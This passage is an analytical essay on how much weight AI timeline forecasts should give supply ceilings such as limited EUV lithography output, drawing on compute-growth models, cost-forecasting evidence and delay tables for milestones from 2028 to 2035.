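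Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give a formula for this growth. If a forecaster fits a trend to the last m yearly changes in cost and looks τ years ahead, the squared error in the logarithm of the cost grows roughly in proportion to

*τ + τ² ÷ m*

The τ term comes from yearly shocks that add up, and the τ² ÷ m term comes from misjudging the trend. In the paper's data, the logarithm of DRAM's cost fell by 0.45 a year, with a typical yearly deviation of 0.38. A trend fitted to 36 yearly changes predicts a roughly ninefold fall over five years, with a typical error of a factor of about 2.5. Shocks that persist from one year to the next would make this error larger.

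Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity. They could make up to 8,212 test forecasts with the other 53. The split fits the oil and chip cases because most manufactured goods in the sample became steadily cheaper, while oil did not.

This evidence has its own selection bias. Nagy and colleagues used whatever cost and production data they could find that covered at least ten years, so a technology that never reached volume production, such as X-ray lithography, could not have qualified.

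Expert judgement seems to do worse than these formulas. A 2021 study by Meng and co-authors found that the formulas beat the experts, according to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, reports that the study covered six energy technologies and that all the methods tended to predict slower cost falls than occurred. Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond report that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

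### Where the EUV ceiling fits

Patel's ceiling limits a production rate. It involves a single supplier, a multi-year lead time, a known but expensive substitute, and machines that keep getting faster.

The economics of lithography resemble those of packaging. Buyers have plenty of money, the scarce equipment costs little compared with the data centres that depend on it, and ASML raised its plans within months as orders grew. But ASML can't expand nearly as fast. TSMC's packaging capacity grew 2.6-fold in one year, while ASML is planning or studying increases of 30 percent a year. Patel says ASML's supply chain includes more than ten thousand suppliers, and many of them would have to expand too.

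Gas turbines are a closer comparison on speed because their makers also have far more orders than they can fill. But data-centre developers who can't get a turbine can still use fuel cells, batteries or the grid, while chipmakers without EUV have only DUV, and the world's existing 7 nm fabs could match just 2 to 8 percent of the 200 gigawatts.

Patel's estimate also resembles the lithographers' limit of 1,440 nanometres, because it assumes today's throughput. But the possible error is much smaller, since even the rated speed ASML expects its machines to reach in 2031 is only 4.4 times Patel's figure.

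The wait for more output depends on how quickly ASML and Zeiss can train people and make more mirrors. No finite stock is running out, so the decades-long decline of US oil is a poor guide. If this expansion takes three years, the orders that customers began to discuss in late 2026 would raise output from late 2029, after the date when Patel forecasts the limit will bind.

Until then, AI companies can more easily increase output by taking EUV machine time from other chipmakers. AI chips need only about a quarter of the machines' time in 2026, so diverting all the rest to them could by itself increase their output roughly fourfold.

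Patel's March 2026 forecast for the end of 2030 looks nearly five years ahead, and Brandt considers bottom-up models useful for three to five years. Patel similarly says that land purchases, permits and turbine orders allow reasonably accurate estimates of data-centre capacity in the near term, but that by 2035 the error bars are so large that an estimate is hard to make.

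## How much weight AI timeline models should give supply ceilings

A tenfold increase in compute takes 2.5 years if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and 10.3 years if it grows 1.25-fold a year. Europe 2031 projects that growth will slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031. If AI needs ten times today's compute to reach a given level of ability, choosing 1.25-fold rather than 2.5-fold growth moves the forecast date back by almost eight years, but the choice hardly matters if AI needs little more compute than companies will have in 2027.

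### Compute in the main forecasts

The best-known early timeline models started from an estimate of how much compute AI would need. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra based this estimate on the compute needed to train something like a human brain, allowed for better algorithms, and got a median date of 2050 for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Tom Davidson's 2023 model added the effect of AI speeding up its own development and predicted 2040 for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do almost everything. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson's model assumed, and with newer data it gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, roughly a decade earlier, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

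Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), written for *AI 2027*, builds its estimate from the supply chain by multiplying three yearly growth rates: 1.35x for chip efficiency, 1.65x for the total chip area produced, and 1.5x for the leading AI company's share of the world's compute. The first two give growth of about 2.25x a year in the world's compute, and all three give 3.4x for the leading company. Dean expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit production until 2027, after which a shortage of wafers would slow the growth of chip production from 1.65x to about 1.25x a year.

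Dean's forecast of 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025 was close to Epoch AI's later estimate of about 20 million. But Dean put their power demand at 15 gigawatts, half of Epoch AI's estimate of AI data-centre power capacity. Dean had assumed 750 watts per H100-equivalent, while Epoch AI's two figures imply about 1,500. Wafers also ran short sooner than Dean expected, with 3 nm capacity already tight in March 2026.

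Europe 2031 builds on this work. Dean's forecast implied 435 gigawatts of AI compute worldwide in 2030, which the AI Futures Project later cut to 300. According to an earlier draft, Europe 2031 extended the new figure by a year with a logistic curve, which gave 373 gigawatts in 2031 and therefore the 1.25-fold growth (373 ÷ 300 ≈ 1.24). A logistic curve always levels off, as Hubbert's did, so part of the slowdown comes from the choice of curve and is not separate evidence about EUV machines.

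The AI Futures Project also assumes in its current model that compute growth will slow, and gives chip production, investment, recruitment and energy as possible reasons. In December 2025, the group explained why its median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers had moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Slower growth in compute and in the number of researchers accounted for about one of those five years. Another year came from modelling the compute that experiments need. The group told a reader that slower growth in later years also lengthens the late tail of its forecast.

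These assumptions go out of date quickly. The AI Futures Project said in August 2026 that it had not updated its compute figures since December 2025, and one of its authors, Brendan Halstead, had become more optimistic about AI spending since then. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design or production.

The group's latest forecast depends much more on how fast AI research is going. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large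 by November.

All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up its AI. Most of their simple extrapolations, based on measures such as the share of research tasks that AI has automated, put the milestone between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These dates fall before 2029, so ASML's output that year has almost no bearing on them.

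### Limits set by money and lead times

Compute growth could slow before any machine becomes scarce if investors don't pay for it fast enough. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors would raise spending in steps, waiting to see the return on each before paying for the next. Larger steps take longer, since a company can rent a few hundred chips immediately, but adding hundreds of billions of dollars' worth requires new fabs. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold rise in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time.

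OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI's adjustment delays this to around 2035. The increase is less than two tenfold steps, so adding the longer lead time only once would delay the date by less than two years. The delay reaches five years because Epoch AI adds up the delays along the way. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that investors wait for returns from each round of investment before committing to the next.

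Epoch AI lists several reasons why the effect could be smaller. Each tenfold increase might add only four months. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and governments could pay for a crash programme. Better forecasts of what AI will earn would also let investors commit earlier. A company whose total compute grows more slowly can still keep enlarging its training runs about fivefold a year for another year or two by giving them a larger share of that compute.

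So far, spending has not shown the slowdown this argument predicts. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But much of that spending pays for data centres that companies planned one or two years earlier, so it is only a weak test of how the longer lead times expected later in the decade will affect spending.

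*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) makes a simpler argument about money. The computing power of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026. Improvements in price and performance accounted for 1.4-fold of this, and higher spending for the rest. On that trend, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become far more capable by then. If spending stopped growing, compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year, and it would take another 22 years to repeat the 2,000-fold increase that Nesov projects for 2022 to 2028.

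A commenter on the post argued from the supply side that chip production might grow 1.3-fold a year and chip efficiency 1.2-fold, or about 1.55-fold combined. Nesov reached nearly the same figure by assuming that investment would grow 1.1-fold a year, and moved the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. The two calculations share many assumptions about the industry, so their agreement is only modest support for the figure. But they suggest that growth of around 1.5-fold a year is a more sensible assumption for a slowdown than no growth.

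Nesov does not particularly expect this future but says nobody can rule it out. It requires AI to fall short of transformative commercial success by about 2029. That looks less likely after the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion.

### From slower compute to slower progress

A forecaster still has to estimate how much a compute slowdown would delay AI capabilities. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates this delay for METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given reliability. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50 percent reliability doubled about every seven months.

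In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of the total, then

*growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute*

where each growth rate is the yearly change in the logarithm. The constant γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1 percent more training compute with unchanged algorithms. The ratio λ/β is the percentage improvement in algorithms that follows, in the long run, from 1 percent more compute for experiments. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the horizon.

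Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. On a logarithmic scale, the horizon rose roughly linearly with compute and at a similar slope in both families, though it flattened somewhat for the largest models. They estimate γ at 0.454 and take λ/β to be about 0.95 from earlier work, so γ(1 + λ/β) is about 0.89.

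With OpenAI's compute growing fourfold a year, the formula gives a doubling time of 6.8 months for the horizon, close to the seven months METR measured. At 2.5-fold growth, the horizon would double every 10 months, and at 1.25-fold growth, only every three and a half years.

Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, and find that AI would reach 50 percent reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they need comes after growth has slowed. If each increase in compute also helps less than the one before, as the flattening may suggest, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

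Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not research labour, limits the search for better algorithms. Adding human researchers to their model changes little, since halving compute growth would still cut the horizon's growth by about 45 percent. Adding AI researchers could change the result a great deal, because if AI can raise the rate of discovery without more compute, slower compute growth no longer means proportionally slower progress. They say their model does not apply in that case.

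Recent progress has already been faster than the formula predicts. By late 2025, the AI Futures Project was citing a doubling time of about four months for newer models. Under the formula, OpenAI's compute would have had to grow about tenfold a year to produce that pace, but it grew about fourfold. The group's preferred explanation at the time was that companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. Companies can't keep expanding it so fast once it takes up most of their training compute, so the formula may fit better again later. METR's estimate of a speed-up caused by AI is now a second explanation, and that effect would not fade in the same way.

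### Why a cap on gigawatts is not a cap on progress

Europe 2031 forecasts 1.25-fold growth in gigawatts. Chips also do more work per watt each year, a leading company can take a larger share of the world's chips, and its researchers can find better algorithms. The table adds these three sources of growth one at a time. It uses the 1.3-fold yearly gain in computing per gigawatt that OpenAI's figures imply and Dean's 1.5-fold growth in the leading company's share. For algorithms, it uses the ratio of 0.95, so they improve more slowly when compute grows more slowly.

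| What grows | Growth a year | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| The world's AI capacity in gigawatts | 1.25 | 10.3 |
| The world's AI computing power | 1.63 | 4.7 |
| The leading company's computing power | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| The leading company's effective compute | 5.7 | 1.3 |

With all three gains, a tenfold rise takes little more than a year. Putting the 1.25 directly into a model that takes effective compute as its input would make the model greatly underestimate growth.

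The gain in share is the least durable of the three. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent. Adding xAI brings their share to 20 to 30 percent. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, but their frontier AI divisions probably use only half of that. The five developers with the most compute therefore had less than half of the world's supply. Much of the rest goes to recommendation systems, smaller AI companies and other kinds of model.

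In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the total triples. They reach 40 percent in about two and a half years and 80 percent within five. If the total slowed to 1.25-fold growth and the two companies tried to keep growing 2.5-fold, their share would double every year and go from 20 to 80 percent in two years.

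The two companies may also have used up much of their room to gain share before EUV machines run short. If their share grows by a third each year from 17.5 percent at the end of 2025, it would reach about 41 percent by the end of 2028. It could then grow at most 2.4-fold, and probably less, because Google and Meta want chips too. A timeline model should therefore stop the growth in share after a few years, even if it leaves everything else unchanged.

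After that, keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling the world's yearly spending on AI chips and data centres, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to accelerate the whole economy. But it does not expect progress to stop when growth slows, because companies can still develop new models with a fixed amount of compute.

Total compute also keeps growing for years after production levels off. Suppose chip production has been growing 2.5-fold a year and then stays flat. If no chips are retired, the stock still grows 1.6-fold in the first year, 1.4-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. Better chips would add to this growth. A ceiling on yearly production therefore slows the growth of a company's compute gradually, even if the ceiling is rigid.

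### A ceiling as a probability distribution

A timeline model can include a supply ceiling without treating it as a fixed number. The modeller first estimates the uncertainty in each term. For illustration, suppose there is a two-thirds chance that the estimated number of EUV machines is within a factor of 1.2 of the truth, that throughput is within 1.3, and that AI's share of the machines is within 1.4. If the errors are independent, the logarithms of these factors combine like this:

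*√(0.18² + 0.26² + 0.34²) ≈ 0.46*

This is the logarithm of about 1.6. Suppose the central estimate for total EUV output is 250 gigawatts a year, which is within the range that the evidence of late 2026 supports, and AI gets half of it. The ceiling for AI is then 125 gigawatts a year, with a two-thirds chance of being between about 80 and 200.

Dividing 0.46 by the gap between the growth rates of demand and the ceiling gives the uncertainty, in years, about when demand meets the ceiling. If demand grows 2.5-fold a year, the uncertainty is about half a year when the ceiling on compute is fixed, and almost nine months when better chips raise it 1.3-fold a year. On Patel's path, the number of EUV machines also grows by about a fifth a year, which narrows the gap and widens the uncertainty to roughly a year.

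In a shortage, all three terms tend to rise together. If their errors are perfectly correlated, the combined factor is 2.2 and the date moves by about 1.7 years.

After demand meets the ceiling, the model should have growth slow rather than stop. A reasonable value is the 1.63-fold growth a year in the table above, which is close to the 1.55-fold that Nesov and the commenter reached by other methods. At 1.63-fold, progress that would have taken one year at 2.5-fold growth takes about 1.9 years.

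High prices should also raise the ceiling, but only after a delay. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, notes that power generation makes up only about 7 percent of a data centre's cost, so paying double for faster delivery could easily be worthwhile. It calculates that an extra $100 billion for 100 gigawatts of generation would cover 20 years of the turbine makers' investment at the current rate. AI companies could pay a similar premium for more EUV machines, but they would still have to wait for them. A model might therefore keep growth at 1.63-fold for three years and then raise it to twofold as the new capacity arrives.

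The table shows the average delay to a milestone, by the date a model without a ceiling would give for it. Patel expects EUV to become the limit in 2028 or 2029, so the calculation centres that date on January 2029, with a standard deviation of one year. The calculation measures progress by the logarithm of compute. In the last column, half of the progress before the slowdown comes from sources that would continue at the same rate without more compute.

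| Date without a ceiling | Delay if slow growth lasts (years) | Delay if growth recovers after three years | Delay if growth recovers and half of progress needs no extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Less than 0.1 |
| January 2029 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| January 2030 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| January 2032 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| January 2035 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

The ceiling delays a milestone expected by the end of 2027 by about a month at most, and one expected in 2035 by one to five years. A better estimate of EUV throughput would do little to improve the first forecast. In the second, the exact height of the ceiling matters less than how long a slowdown would last or how much progress depends on compute.

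Most forecasts cover both periods. In August 2026, Halstead gave a 60 percent chance that AI would be able to replace a leading company's programmers by January 2030, and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. If a forecaster gave the same odds but had assumed steady compute growth, applying the table would move the 60 percent date to between spring and the end of 2030, and the 80 percent date to between early 2036 and spring 2040.

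Halstead's own odds should not move this much, because the AI Futures Project's model already allows for slower compute growth. Adding a ceiling to a forecast that already includes a slowdown would count the slowdown twice, so forecasters need to check the compute inputs first.

The table may also put the delays too early. One commenter on Nesov's post expects progress to trail compute because companies need time to learn how to use larger systems. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, the commenter would expect clearly slower progress only in 2031 or 2032. With a two-year lag, a milestone expected in January 2032 would be delayed by about as much as the table shows for one expected in January 2030.

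### Reasons to give ceilings more or less weight

The table covers only one ceiling, but AI companies face several. Memory makers expect shortages into 2028, power may fall short in some regions, and investors may hesitate. If three independent limits each have a 16 percent chance of slowing growth before 2028, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will. Recent sales data already reflect some of these limits, because the recent 2.5-fold growth in chip sales happened during shortages of packaging and memory. A model that starts from recent sales shouldn't subtract the effect of those shortages again.

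Compute may also matter after AI has automated AI research. In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's model, a company that automates its coding becomes increasingly short of compute for experiments. At the median settings, better judgement about which experiments to run is not enough on its own to keep progress accelerating. In some simulations, progress stops accelerating until more compute arrives. If that is right, a supply ceiling could delay further advances even if a superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027. Lifland and colleagues think this delay may well be short, since they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

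Two other considerations favour giving supply ceilings less weight. In most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, the majority of progress comes from software. AI might also speed up hardware production, which the group's model leaves out. Halstead thinks including this effect would make it quite unlikely that AI takes more than five years to get from automated coding to outperforming top experts at everything. But new fabs and mirror workshops take years to build, so faster chip design would help sooner than faster construction.

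The record of past ceilings on production rates supports giving supply ceilings some weight in AI timeline models, but not treating them as hard limits. For forecasts centred on 2027, ignoring the EUV ceiling causes only a small error. For dates after about 2030, forecasts from a model in which compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, with no allowance for supply limits, are likely to be too early unless the model assumes that AI has already begun to transform the economy.

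### Evidence that should change the weight

Some of the assumptions in this calculation can be tested soon, because ASML has promised a new long-term forecast in June 2027. If ASML plans to keep raising output by 30 percent a year after 2028, the slowdown should be shorter than three years. If it plans to stop at about 110 machines a year, the first column of the table becomes more plausible for the early 2030s.

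The largest data centres will show whether a general slowdown has reached the leading companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown at the same rate since 2022. If the doubling time for the single-site record rose to well over a year, that would mean the leading companies were slowing too. Once OpenAI and Anthropic use about half of the world's compute, they can no longer grow much faster than the total, so their share is also worth tracking.

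Rental prices can help distinguish scarce supply from weak demand. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, which suggests that buyers wanted more than they could get. If compute growth slows while rental prices keep rising, limited supply is the likely cause, and the ceiling deserves more weight. If growth slows and prices fall, investors or customers have lost interest, and more EUV machines would not speed it up.

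The most useful test would compare the speed of AI research with the growth of compute. If METR keeps finding a large speed-up from AI after compute growth has slowed, Whitfill and colleagues' formula overstates the delay, and the last column of the table is more accurate. If the speed-up shrinks as researchers wait longer for chips to run their experiments, forecasts for the 2030s should move towards the first column.
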